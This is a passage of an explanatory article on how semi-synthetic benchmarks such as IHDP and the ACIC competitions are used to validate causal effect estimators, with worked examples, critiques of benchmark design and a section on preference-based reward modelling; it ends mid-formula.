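# How far semi-synthetic ground truth can validate causal debiasing methods

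## Causal effects, confounding and why test data are simulated

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as the effect of a drug on blood pressure, a training course on wages, or a longer answer on a reader's opinion of a chatbot. People who get a treatment usually differ from those who do not, since doctors give drugs to the sick and keen workers sign up for courses. Simply comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the treatment with the existing differences between them. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the treatment by chance. When treatment was not randomised, researchers use causal debiasing methods, which reweight, match or model the records to estimate what causes an outcome rather than what merely accompanies it. These methods are hard to check because real data almost never contain the true effect. Most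 tests therefore use partly or wholly simulated data, where researchers know the true effect because they set it themselves.

### Potential outcomes and average effects

Statisticians usually define causal effects using potential outcomes. A unit, such as a patient or a pupil, either gets a treatment or does not. Y(1) is the outcome the unit would have with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome it would have without, and the effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these outcomes can be observed, so the other is always missing. For this reason, *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) describes the estimation of effects as, in a sense, "a missing data problem".

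We can't observe the outcome for the same person or thing both with and without a treatment at the same time. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this obstacle its usual name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score at the end of the year, but never the score the same child would have had that year under the old programme. Flicking a light switch lets us see the room both ways, but we can attribute the difference to the switch only if we assume that nothing else changed in between. If the light had already been going on and off by itself, one flick would prove little.

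The statistical way round the problem is to give up on the single unit and estimate an average. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population, and some units can supply information about Y(1) while others supply it about Y(0). The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same mean among units with given characteristics, or covariates, such as age or blood type. In symbols, with X for the covariates:

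ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

A treatment can have an ATE of zero and still change the outcome for many people. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has an invented table of both potential outcomes for twenty members of Zeus's family, each a candidate for a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the ATE is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. Real records would show only one of the two outcomes for each person, so no method could tell which twelve the transplant affected.

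### Two groups, one confounder

In this example, there are 500 people, half of them young and half old. Everyone in an age group has the same pair of potential outcomes, which keeps the arithmetic easy to follow, and higher outcomes are better.

| Group | Outcome if treated | Outcome if untreated | Number treated | Number untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 12 | 10 | 200 | 50 |
| Old | 6 | 4 | 50 | 200 |

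The treatment adds 2 for everybody, so the ATE is 2 and so is the CATE at either age. The treated average is (200 × 12 + 50 × 6) / 250 = 10.8 and the untreated average is (50 × 10 + 200 × 4) / 250 = 5.2, so simply comparing the two groups gives an effect of 5.6, nearly three times the true one. The extra 3.6 comes from age. Most of the treated are young, and the treated group would have averaged 8.8 even without treatment, compared with 5.2 for the untreated. Age is a confounder because it influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare.

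Comparing within age groups corrects the estimate. The difference is 12 − 10 = 2 among the young and 6 − 4 = 2 among the old, so the average weighted by group size is also 2.

Inverse propensity weighting is another way to get the same number. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability that a unit with characteristics x receives the treatment. Here it is 200/250 = 0.8 for the young and 0.2 for the old. The analyst weights each person by one divided by the probability of the treatment that person received. A treated young person counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and a treated old person, who was less likely to be treated, counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 200 treated young therefore stand for 250 people, as do the 50 treated old. Among the untreated, each of the 50 young counts as 5 and each of the 200 old as 1.25, so both age groups again come to 250. The weighted averages are 9 for the treated and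 7 for the untreated, a difference of 2.

The weights create a pseudo-population of 1,000 in which every person appears once with the treatment and once without, so age no longer predicts treatment. *Causal Inference* includes a proof that weighting and the group-by-group comparison are mathematically equivalent. In practice, weighting requires the analyst to model the treatment, while the group-by-group comparison requires a model of the outcome. This difference hardly matters with two groups, but with fifty covariates almost every person is a group of one. A theorem of Rosenbaum and Rubin is useful then, because it shows that adjusting for the single number e(x) is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed covariates.

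The main assumption behind adjusting for observed variables is ignorability, which means that, given those variables, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes, so no confounder is hidden. Suppose the doctors in the example also preferred to treat non-smokers, but nobody recorded who smoked. The treated young patients would then be healthier than the untreated young patients to begin with, and neither calculation above would show this. Analysts cannot test ignorability because they would need to know how the treated patients would have fared untreated, and those outcomes are missing. Recording more covariates makes the assumption more believable but cannot establish it.

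The calculations also need overlap (or positivity), the condition that every kind of unit has some chance of receiving each treatment. If the doctors had treated all 250 young people, the figure of 10 would not appear in the records, and the weight for an untreated young person would be one divided by zero. An analyst can often check overlap by looking at the data. A well-run randomised trial secures both conditions by design, and its propensity score is known. Outside trials, researchers almost always have to estimate the score.

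### Why a held-out test set does not help

To test a machine learning model such as an image classifier, researchers hide the labels of some photographs, have the model predict them and count the errors. *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with estimating individual-level effects. The label for such an effect would have to be Y(1) − Y(0), which ordinary datasets do not contain.

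Scoring a method on the observed outcomes can favor a model with the wrong causal effect, as the two-group example shows. Suppose the records leave out age, so that a model can only predict one value for the treated and one for the untreated. On held-out records from the same source, the predictions 10.8 and 5.2 have a mean squared error of 5.76. The predictions 9 and 7, which are the true population averages with and without treatment, have a mean squared error of 9. The model with an effect of 5.6 therefore scores better than the model with the correct effect of 2. If the records had included age, a good predictor would also have given the right effect, but it is uncertain whether the records include every confounder.

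Simulation removes the difficulty because whoever writes the program knows both potential outcomes for everyone. It is therefore widely used. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 111 papers on causal modelling from computer science venues between 2014 and 2018. Of the 91 that reported any evaluation, 74 used synthetic data, 30 of them exclusively. Only six compared a method's estimates with the measured effects of interventions in a real system.

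### What is real and what is simulated

The data-generating process is the set of rules that produces treatments and outcomes. It is known in a simulation but unknown in reality, and test data differ in how much of it the researcher wrote.

| Test data | Covariates | Who gets the treatment | Outcomes | Answer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Exact effect for every unit |
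| Semi-synthetic | Real | Real or simulated | Simulated, wholly or in part | Exact effect for every unit |
| Subsampled trial | Real | Randomised, then a simulated selection | Real | The trial's estimate of the ATE |
| Observational data paired with a trial | Real | Real | Real | The trial's estimate of the ATE |

Semi-synthetic data come in several forms. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) takes diagnoses, demographic details and doctors' notes from a database of intensive-care patients and specifies the remaining relationships by formula. The widely used IHDP benchmark keeps the covariates and treatments from a real childcare trial, drops some treated children to create an imbalance, and simulates the outcomes. Curth and colleagues discuss an option that simulates less, keeping real untreated outcomes as Y(0) and simulating only the effect that turns them into Y(1). Researchers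 can also fit a model to real data and use it to generate the outcomes, though the benchmark may favour methods that resemble the model.

In a subsampled trial, the outcomes are real and the researcher adds only the confounding. For example, a trial of 800 people might have 200 treated and 200 untreated people in each of two age groups, young and old. Removing 150 of the untreated young and 150 of the treated old leaves the confounded table above. The researcher then runs a method on the remaining 500 records and checks its estimate against the result of the full trial. Some papers, including *Position: Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025), count such data as semi-synthetic too. It is still worth distinguishing them from data with simulated outcomes, because a trial shows only one outcome per person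 and so can be used to check an estimated ATE but not individual effects.

Paired data go back to 1986, when the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether non-experimental methods could reproduce the result of a randomised evaluation of an American job-training programme. His conclusion was discouraging, but *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) finds that these methods can sometimes reproduce the experimental result.

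A few unusual datasets also contain real values for both potential outcomes. For example, one can run the same database query under two software settings, or use each twin's outcome as the other's missing outcome. Such data are attractive but exist in only a handful of domains.

Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, compare these options by how easy the data are to get, whether errors in the test can be attributed to the method, and whether performance carries over to other settings. Fully synthetic data do very well on the first two criteria and badly on the third. Semi-synthetic outcomes give an exact answer but sacrifice more realism than it may seem, because the formula for the outcome also fixes how strongly each covariate matters, making the confounding as artificial as the effect. Paired studies are the most realistic but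 rare, and a gap between their results may not be the method's fault if the trial and the observational study recruited different people or defined a variable differently. Subsampled trials score fairly high on all three criteria. The paper advocates this option, so its assessment should be discounted somewhat, but the reasoning seems sound.

Another weakness of simulated data is that the person who designs the test has often designed the method as well. A simulation contains only the influences its author thought of. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) warns that researchers who simulate from real texts could unintentionally pick features they know their method will recover. According to Poinsot and colleagues, tests typically use data that satisfy every assumption the method needs. They still argue that synthetic experiments are indispensable because only these experiments let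 researchers break one assumption at a time and observe the effect, but they complain that few researchers do so.

### Preferences as outcomes

The same difficulties turn up in the training of language models. Developers show people two responses to a prompt and record which one they prefer. They fit a reward model to these choices, so that it gives preferred responses higher scores, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams from match results. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then

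P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the sum of −log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser) over the recorded pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the data can determine differences in reward but not absolute levels.

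Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Each response has a fixed true value given the prompt, each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. The last condition is strong. It fails, for example, if the people who judge medical answers systematically favour long ones.

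The data are also sparse, because a given response typically appears in a single comparison. By contrast, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots with the same formula had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. A reward model therefore has to generalise from features of the text, and some features that correlate with approval in the data are superficial. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists length, bullet points and a confident tone.

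*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes preference learning in terms of potential outcomes. The unit is the person judging, the treatment is the prompt and two responses that the person sees, and the outcome is the preference label. Each person has a potential label for every possible combination of prompt and responses, but the data contain only the label for the combination they saw. Ignorability here means that which texts people see is unrelated to how they would judge them, an assumption that can fail when users write their own prompts. Overlap cannot hold for the texts themselves, because any dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The paper instead requires overlap among a smaller set of underlying features, such as topic, tone and length, and assumes that these features capture everything about a text that affects its reward.

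The analogy with a drug is loose because there is no single "untreated" state. The effect of interest is the difference in reward between two texts, or the change in reward from altering one feature and leaving the rest alone. But held-out data have the same problem here. Researchers can measure how often a reward model correctly predicts unseen labels, but if those labels come from the same users with the same habits, a model that has learned to reward length may still do well. So researchers again add a bias of known form to the data and test whether a method removes it.

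Suppose a method estimates an effect of 2 from simulated data in which the programmer set the effect to 2. The programmer also made treatment depend on age alone and gave the method everyone's age. In hospital records or logs of chatbot conversations, treatment may depend on things nobody recorded. Failing under the simulation's easy conditions would be a bad sign, but it is harder to tell what success shows about using the method where the true effect is unknown.

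## The IHDP benchmark and the methods it favours

The best-known semi-synthetic test of effect estimators is based on the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised trial of specialist childcare and home visits for premature infants with low birth weight. The trial found a positive effect on the children's later cognitive test scores. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill adapted its data to compare ways of estimating an average effect. She unbalanced the two groups and replaced the test scores with simulated ones. Machine-learning researchers began using her data in 2016 for the harder task of estimating the effect on each child. By 2021, according to Curth and colleagues, almost every paper that proposed an algorithm for this task at a major machine-learning conference had used her data.

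### From the trial to the benchmark

Hill removed the treated children whose mothers were not white and kept all the untreated children. That left 747 children, 139 treated and 608 untreated, each with 25 covariates. Six covariates are continuous, including birth weight, head circumference and the mother's age. The other 19 are yes-or-no variables, such as whether the child is a twin, whether the mother smoked and whether the family attended a particular trial site.

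The 25 covariates, listed in Vincent Dorie's script for generating the data, *examples/ihdp_sim/data.R*, do not include the mother's race. The simulated outcomes depend only on the listed covariates, so ignorability holds by construction and omitting race does not create a hidden confounder. But the confounding is unusual. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, a covariate in the remaining records predicts treatment only as far as it predicts the mother's race, apart from chance imbalances. Overlap is also poor, because a child whose covariates make it nearly certain that the mother was not white has almost no treated counterpart. *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2021) states that the benchmark does not satisfy the overlap condition.

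In the version that most machine-learning papers use, the outcomes follow two formulas:

Y(0) = exp((x + A)β) + noise

Y(1) = xβ − ω + noise

Here x is the child's row of covariates and β is a list of coefficients, so xβ is a weighted sum, called the linear predictor. A adds 0.5 to every covariate, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The program draws β afresh for every run. Each coefficient is 0 with probability 0.6 and takes each of the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with probability 0.1, so on average ten of the 25 covariates matter. The script also draws a random intercept between −1 and 1. Finally, it chooses the offset ω so that the average effect among the treated children is exactly 4. The true CATE is therefore

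τ(x) = xβ − ω − exp((x + A)β)

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the shift A is zero and that ω is −5, which adds 5 to the treated outcome.

| Linear predictor | Expected outcome, untreated | Expected outcome, treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 8.0 | −12.1 |

In this example, no child can gain more than 4, but the possible harm is unlimited because the exponential grows faster than the straight line. This feature causes most of the benchmark's difficulty.

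Papers label these formulas inconsistently. Hill called her linear outcomes A and the exponential ones B, and *Black Box Causal Inference* (2025) keeps her labels. In Dorie's software package, however, the exponential version is setting "A", while "B" and "C" add squares and products of the covariates, although a comment in the script describes the three letters as coming "from the original paper". *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) reports using the package but describes A as linear and B as exponential. *A Free Lunch with Influence Functions?* (2022) correctly matches the package's A to Hill's B, but puts the exponential in the treated group instead of the untreated one. Anyone comparing error rates between papers therefore needs to check the formula rather than the letter. Linear regression has the right form for both groups in Hill's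 A, but only for the treated group in her B. The ready-made files that many papers download, IHDP-100 and IHDP-1000, hold 100 and 1,000 runs of the exponential version.

### Measuring the error

The usual score is the PEHE, short for "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects". Despite the name it measures error, so lower is better:

PEHE = √[(1/n) Σ (τ̂(xᵢ) − τ(xᵢ))²]

where τ̂ is the estimated effect and the sum runs over n children. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, compute the true effect from the expected outcomes, without the noise. The choice matters. Both outcomes have noise with a standard deviation of 1, so if the score used the noisy outcomes, even a perfect estimate of the CATE would have an error of about 1.4.

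A method can estimate the average effect accurately and still have a high PEHE. If it overestimates the effect by 3 for half the children and underestimates it by 3 for the other half, its ATE is exactly right but its PEHE is 3.

### Direct and indirect estimators

Many of the methods compared on IHDP are meta-learners, which turn any prediction method into an effect estimator. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, named three, including the T-learner and the S-learner. The T-learner ("two") fits one model to the treated and another to the untreated, then subtracts the predictions. The S-learner ("single") fits one model to everybody with treatment as an extra covariate, then predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026)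 sums up their known weaknesses. An S-learner may miss the treatment's effect, since treatment is only one covariate among many. A T-learner smooths its two models separately, so the difference between them can look like a varying effect when the true effect is close to zero.

The X-learner tries to fix this. Künzel and colleagues give an example with only ten treated units, many untreated ones and a constant effect of 1. The untreated outcome jumps as the covariate changes. A model can follow the jumps with so much untreated data, but a sensible analyst would fit only a straight line to ten treated points. Subtracting one model from the other then gives an estimated effect that jumps, even though the true effect is constant. The X-learner instead subtracts the untreated model's prediction from each treated unit's observed outcome, which gives a rough individual effect. For each untreated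 unit, it subtracts the observed outcome from the treated model's prediction. It then fits a model to each set of rough effects and averages the two models, usually with the propensity score as the weight. In the example, it can rely mostly on the effects imputed for the treated units, where the jumps cancel.

The R-learner predicts the outcome and the treatment from the covariates, subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and estimates the treatment effect from how the two remainders are related. In the earlier example with two age groups, the young had a 0.8 chance of treatment and an average outcome of 11.6. A treated young person has an outcome of 12, which is 0.4 above the average, and a treatment value of 1, which is 0.2 above the average. An untreated young person has an outcome of 10, which is 1.6 below the average, and a treatment value of 0, which is 0.8 below. In both cases,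 dividing the outcome difference by the treatment difference gives the true effect of 2.

The DR-learner ("doubly robust") gives each person a pseudo-outcome and then fits a model to the pseudo-outcomes:

μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + [(W − ê(x)) / (ê(x)(1 − ê(x)))] × (Y − μ̂_W(x))

W is 1 for the treated and 0 for the untreated, ê is the estimated propensity score, and μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. The last term corrects those predictions using the observed error. If the outcome model predicts 0 for everybody, the pseudo-outcome is 15 for each of the 200 treated young people and −50 for each of the 50 untreated ones, and the average is (3,000 − 2,500) / 250 = 2, which is right again. The average would also be right with a bad propensity score and a good outcome model. But the individual values vary widely, and more so as the propensity score approaches 0 or 1. Fisher's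 *Inverse-Variance Weighting for Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* shows that the R-learner amounts to a regression on pseudo-outcomes that gives the most unstable records less weight.

Curth and colleagues call the S- and T-learners indirect, because they estimate the two outcomes and subtract one from the other to get the effect. The X-, R- and DR-learners are direct, because their last step fits a model to the effect itself. Causal forests, which economists already use in applied work, are also direct, and average many decision trees built to estimate effects. Theory gives a fairly clear idea of when each approach should do better. The mean squared error of an indirect estimate is at most twice the sum of the errors on the two outcomes, so this bound depends mostly on the outcome that is harder to estimate. Some direct methods can be as accurate as if they had been fitted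 to the individual effects, which gives them an advantage when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. For example, a drug might lower everyone's blood pressure by about the same amount, even though blood pressure itself depends on age, diet and much else. Direct methods lose this advantage when the effect is as complicated as the outcomes.

TARNet, the neural network that made IHDP famous, is an indirect method. Its first layers process the covariates of all the children together, and the network then splits into two "heads", one for each potential outcome. Each child's record updates the shared layers and only the head for the treatment that child received. Shalit and colleagues introduced TARNet along with a variant called CFR, which adds a penalty when the shared layers represent the treated and untreated groups differently. The penalty comes from their proof that the error in the estimated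 effects cannot exceed a sum made up of the prediction errors in the two groups and a measure of the distance between the groups, which is zero in a randomised trial.

### Why TARNet beat the causal forest

Shalit and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 runs. The table gives errors for children with one observed outcome and for new children.

| Method | PEHE | PEHE, new children | Error in average effect | Error in average effect, new children |
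|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear regression | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Causal forest | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Separate linear regressions | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| TARNet | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| CFR (Wasserstein distance) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The single linear regression gives every child the same effect, so its PEHE of 5.8 is a useful baseline. The causal forest cuts that error by about a third and TARNet by about 85%. But two separate linear regressions, one for each group, beat the causal forest on PEHE, and they beat TARNet on the average effect for children in the sample. They do well partly because one of the two outcomes is linear, which is a reason to doubt that the table ranks the methods by general quality.

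Curth and colleagues tried to explain the gap between TARNet's error of 0.88 and the causal forest's 3.8. The two methods differ in both model type (neural network or forest) and estimation strategy (indirect or direct), so they added other combinations, including random forests as S- and T-learners, a neural T-learner and a neural R-learner. They ran every method with standard settings on the 100 runs of IHDP-100, five times each, and measured the error on held-out children.

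Curth and colleagues first found that the runs of IHDP differ so much that they hardly form one dataset. The standard deviation of the true effects among the test children ranged from 0.04 in one run to 51.51 in another. When few coefficients differ from zero, the linear predictor barely varies, so the exponential and the straight line run almost parallel and every child gets nearly the same effect. When many differ from zero, the exponential dominates and the effects vary widely. Hill's offset holds the average effect on the treated at 4 in every run but does not limit this spread. All the children benefit in the runs with a small spread, but some are severely harmed in those with a large spread, which does not fit the original trial's results. As far as Curth and colleagues know, Hill never meant the formulas to imitate a realistic scenario.

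PEHE is usually averaged over runs, which therefore lets a few extreme runs decide the ranking. For example, if method P has an error of 0.5 in nine runs and 20 in the tenth, its average is 2.45. Method Q, with an error of 1 in the same nine runs and 8 in the tenth, averages 1.7 and ranks higher, although its error is twice as large as P's in nine of the ten runs. Something similar happened on IHDP, where the causal forest did worst in the runs with the most extreme effects, but the forests did better than the neural networks in the runs with a small spread. The extreme runs are also the least realistic, so there is no obvious reason to give them the most weight.

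Curth and colleagues suggest dividing the error by the scale of the run or comparing methods run by run. Kiriakidou and Diou (2023), in *Integrating Nearest Neighbors with Neural Network Models for Treatment Effect Estimation*, plot how often each method comes within a given factor of the best one, and add rank-based tests. Either approach would keep one run from dominating the results, but neither makes the formulas more realistic.

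The forests did badly in the extreme runs because of a few children with the highest linear predictors. A forest predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar children. For a child at the edge of the data, nearly all the similar children are less extreme, so the forest's prediction is far too low where the exponential is steepest. A neural network, by contrast, can continue the curve to the edge of the data. TARNet also had an advantage over separate neural networks, because both of Hill's formulas use the same linear predictor and TARNet's shared layers can learn it from all the children.

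Curth and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the untreated outcome to the formula for the treated one. The exponential then appeared in both outcomes and cancelled in their difference, leaving an effect of xβ − ω. In the earlier numerical example, the effects at linear predictors of 1 and 3 become 6 and 8 instead of 3.3 and −12.1. The covariates, treatments and untreated outcomes stayed unchanged. The change reversed almost every conclusion about which method was better. The causal forest now did best throughout, the direct methods improved relative to the indirect ones, and the neural networks lost their clear advantage over the forests.

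This is strong evidence that the original ranking depended on the formula, but weaker evidence that causal forests are the better choice, since the new formula is also invented and suits direct methods for the same theoretical reason that the old one did not. The experiment also covered only a handful of methods with standard settings, and tuning might have narrowed some of the gaps. Still, such additive effects seem closer to how medical researchers think. Curth and van der Schaar point out in a workshop paper from the same year, *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021), that medical researchers often assume that some characteristics predict a patient's outcome whatever the treatment, and that only some of them change how well the treatment works. On IHDP, every covariate that affects the outcome also changes the treatment effect. A method designed to separate the two kinds of characteristic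 will therefore look bad on the benchmark, even if it would be useful to a doctor.

### How much the score measures confounding

IHDP is supposed to test how well methods cope with non-random treatment. Comparing TARNet with CFR gives one indication of how much this affects the score, because they differ only in CFR's penalty for imbalance between the groups. The penalty reduces the error by 0.17, from 0.88 to 0.71. The gap between TARNet and the causal forest is 2.92, about 17 times as large. The earlier *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016), which introduced the balancing idea, found a similarly modest improvement, with error falling from 1.9 for an ordinary neural network to 1.6 for a balanced one.

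The 0.17 figure does not capture all of the error related to confounding, because any method that models the outcome from the covariates already adjusts for the confounders, and TARNet does this without the penalty. Shalit and colleagues also deliberately worsened the imbalance by dropping 347 children, preferentially the untreated ones who looked most like treated ones, and the penalty still helped. But IHDP gives the method every confounder, so correcting for confounding is largely a matter of fitting the outcome curves, which is the hard part. The strength of the confounding is also rather accidental, because the simulation draws the coefficients without regard to which covariates predict treatment. A cleaner check would be to assign treatment at random, keep the outcome formulas and see how much of each method's error remained.

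Results for the average effect show the same pattern. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) compares an estimator that only models the outcome with a doubly robust one that also uses the propensity score. Their mean squared errors were 1.81 and 1.79 over 1,000 runs, and over 100 runs the outcome model was slightly ahead, at 2.10 against 2.21. However, the outcome model's 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 39% of the 1,000 runs, compared with 69% for the doubly robust estimator. Coverage of 69% is still far too low, but the mean squared errors don't reflect the improvement. Weighting by the propensity score alone reached 99%, with intervals about five times as wide as the doubly robust ones. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the lack of overlap in IHDP can make methods that rely on propensity scores numerically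 unstable, so the benchmark may disadvantage methods designed to handle confounding.

### The case for simulating anyway

Curth and colleagues accept the use of simulated outcomes. Their own study depended on them, since nobody can make the treatment effect in a real trial additive. Like Poinsot and colleagues, they value being able to change one condition at a time, such as the sample size or the shape of the effect. Experts in a field can help pick plausible cases, and simulated data are easier to publish than medical records. But Curth and colleagues object to treating the resulting numbers like scores on real photographs, where the difficulty at least comes from the world.

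Curth and van der Schaar also want fairer comparisons. A new strategy for estimating effects that is implemented with a neural network should be compared with an old strategy that uses the same kind of network, because a comparison with a causal forest changes both the strategy and the type of model. They add that researchers should show how a method's performance changes as conditions move from the most to the least favourable. This seems the more valuable request, because a method that wins on an exponential outcome and loses on an additive effect is useful under conditions that can be described, and a single average hides them.

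Some researchers have accepted the criticism. *A Free Lunch with Influence Functions?* includes IHDP "for completeness" and discounts its own results on it. But the benchmark is still standard. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) calls it the dataset commonly used to benchmark causal models. In March 2026, *Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* called it well established, and in May, *CIVeX* used it to test a safety check for language agents. In November, Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland compared a new Bayesian estimator with DR-, S- and R-learners on 100 IHDP runs in *B-SLIM* and reported a lower mean error in the CATE. They also ran separate simulations in which the effect does or does not have the form their model assumes. Their method wins when its assumptions roughly hold, but loses to a more flexible one when the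 effect is strongly non-linear. These simulations are more useful than the IHDP average for deciding when to use the method.

IHDP is familiar, but its users still make mistakes about where the data came from. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) calls IHDP a "sanity + realism" check and says its covariates come from an observational study. They come from a randomised trial, and Hill introduced the imbalance. The number of runs also varies between papers. *CausalWrap* (2026) uses ten to save computing time, while *Estimating Aleatoric Uncertainty in the Causal Treatment Effect* (2026) uses 1,000. The spread of effects can differ a thousandfold between runs, so an average over ten depends heavily on which ten are used.

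The choice of benchmark matters more when research is automated. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) describes a system in which AI evolves new causal estimators, with PEHE on IHDP among its measures of success. A search that selects programs by that score could produce estimators specialised in one exponential curve and one straight line, even if no person chose to favour those shapes.

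## The ACIC competitions

In 2016 the Atlantic (now American) Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) started a series of contests meant to separate the design of a simulation from the design of the methods it tests. The organisers simulate datasets and keep the true effects secret, and other researchers submit estimates.

Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) explain in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* why they set up the first contest. Papers that introduce a new method typically compare it with two or three others, which the authors know less well and may run with default settings. They also choose the measure of success, and inconclusive comparisons tend to stay unpublished. In a contest, each method comes from someone who wants it to do well.

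### How the 2016 contest worked

The organisers imagined a twin study of whether low birth weight affects a child's IQ. They took 58 plausible covariates from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, which followed more than 55,000 pregnancies from 1959, and kept the 4,802 complete records. They simulated both the treatment and the outcome, whereas IHDP keeps the real treatments. Entrants had to estimate the average effect among the treated units in each dataset, with a 95% interval.

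The organisers varied five properties directly:

| Property | How it varied |
|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | Straight lines, polynomials, jumps or an exponential in the formulas for treatment and outcome |
| Share treated | An expected 35% or 65% |
| Overlap | Full, or with some untreated units that had no chance of treatment |
| Alignment | Usually a 25% or 75% chance that a term in the treatment formula also entered the outcome formula |
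| Effect heterogeneity | No terms, about three or about six that change the effect of treatment |

Alignment determines how many of the covariates are confounders. Suppose the mother's age enters both the treatment and outcome formulas, while her birthplace enters only the treatment formula. A method then has to adjust for age, but adjusting for birthplace removes no bias and can make the estimate noisier. With low alignment, there are a few confounders among many covariates that don't cause bias.

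These properties allow 216 combinations. Dorie and colleagues dropped those they considered trivial or redundant, kept 77 and generated 100 datasets from each, 7,700 in all. In the do-it-yourself version, entrants analysed 20 datasets by hand. In the "black box" version, they submitted a program, which the organisers ran on all 7,700. Their paper compares 15 methods in each version. The organisers could not compete, but they added a plain linear regression to the black-box version as a baseline.

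### Accurate estimates, overconfident intervals

Most of the programs estimated the average effect well, with bias and root mean squared error around 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome or less, while the median true effect was 0.68. The four programs that stood out all fitted a flexible model to the outcome. One was BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up many small decision trees and uses prior distributions to avoid overfitting. Another combined an ensemble called Super Learner with TMLE, a correction that uses the propensity score to adjust an outcome model's estimate of the average effect. Programs that used a flexible model only for who gets treated did worse.

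Dorie and colleagues also tried to work out which methods suit which kinds of data, and mostly failed. Differences between methods accounted for 37% of the variation in (log) bias, differences between the 77 settings for 5%, and differences between datasets drawn from the same setting for over half. The interaction between method and setting, which would show that some methods do better in particular settings, accounted for only about 4%, so a method that did well in one setting did well in almost all of them. In the IHDP experiment, by contrast, one change to a formula reversed the ranking. The results may differ because the IHDP ranking concerned individual-level effects, whereas the contest(s) measured average effects, in which errors on individuals can cancel. The contest's settings also all came from one family of formulas.

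The intervals were much less reliable. BART's 95% intervals contained the true effect in about 82% of the 7,700 datasets. Super Learner with TMLE reached about 83%, and nine methods fell below 75%. After the contest, the organisers gave BART the estimated propensity score as an extra covariate, which raised its coverage to a little over 90% without changing the length of the intervals. Adding TMLE to BART brought coverage close to 95% but made the intervals about 50% longer.

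That advantage of TMLE proved smaller in further tests. Carnegie (2019), in *Comment*, tested combinations of these changes on the contest data and found that TMLE improved coverage less than the others did. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Rejoinder*, quote her figures for a BART program that already had the other improvements. Adding TMLE raised coverage from 91.9% to 92.7%, but it also raised the error from 0.016 to 0.022 and the interval length from 0.04 to 0.07.

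### Which lessons lasted

The 2017 organisers built their data around a problem they did not announce. Hahn, Dorie and Murray (2019), in *Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) Data Analysis Challenge 2017*, call it targeted selection, which means that the chance of treatment depends on how a person would fare untreated. Doctors do this whenever they treat the patients with the worst prognosis. In the simulation, the propensity score was

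π(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(κ₁f(x) + κ₂))

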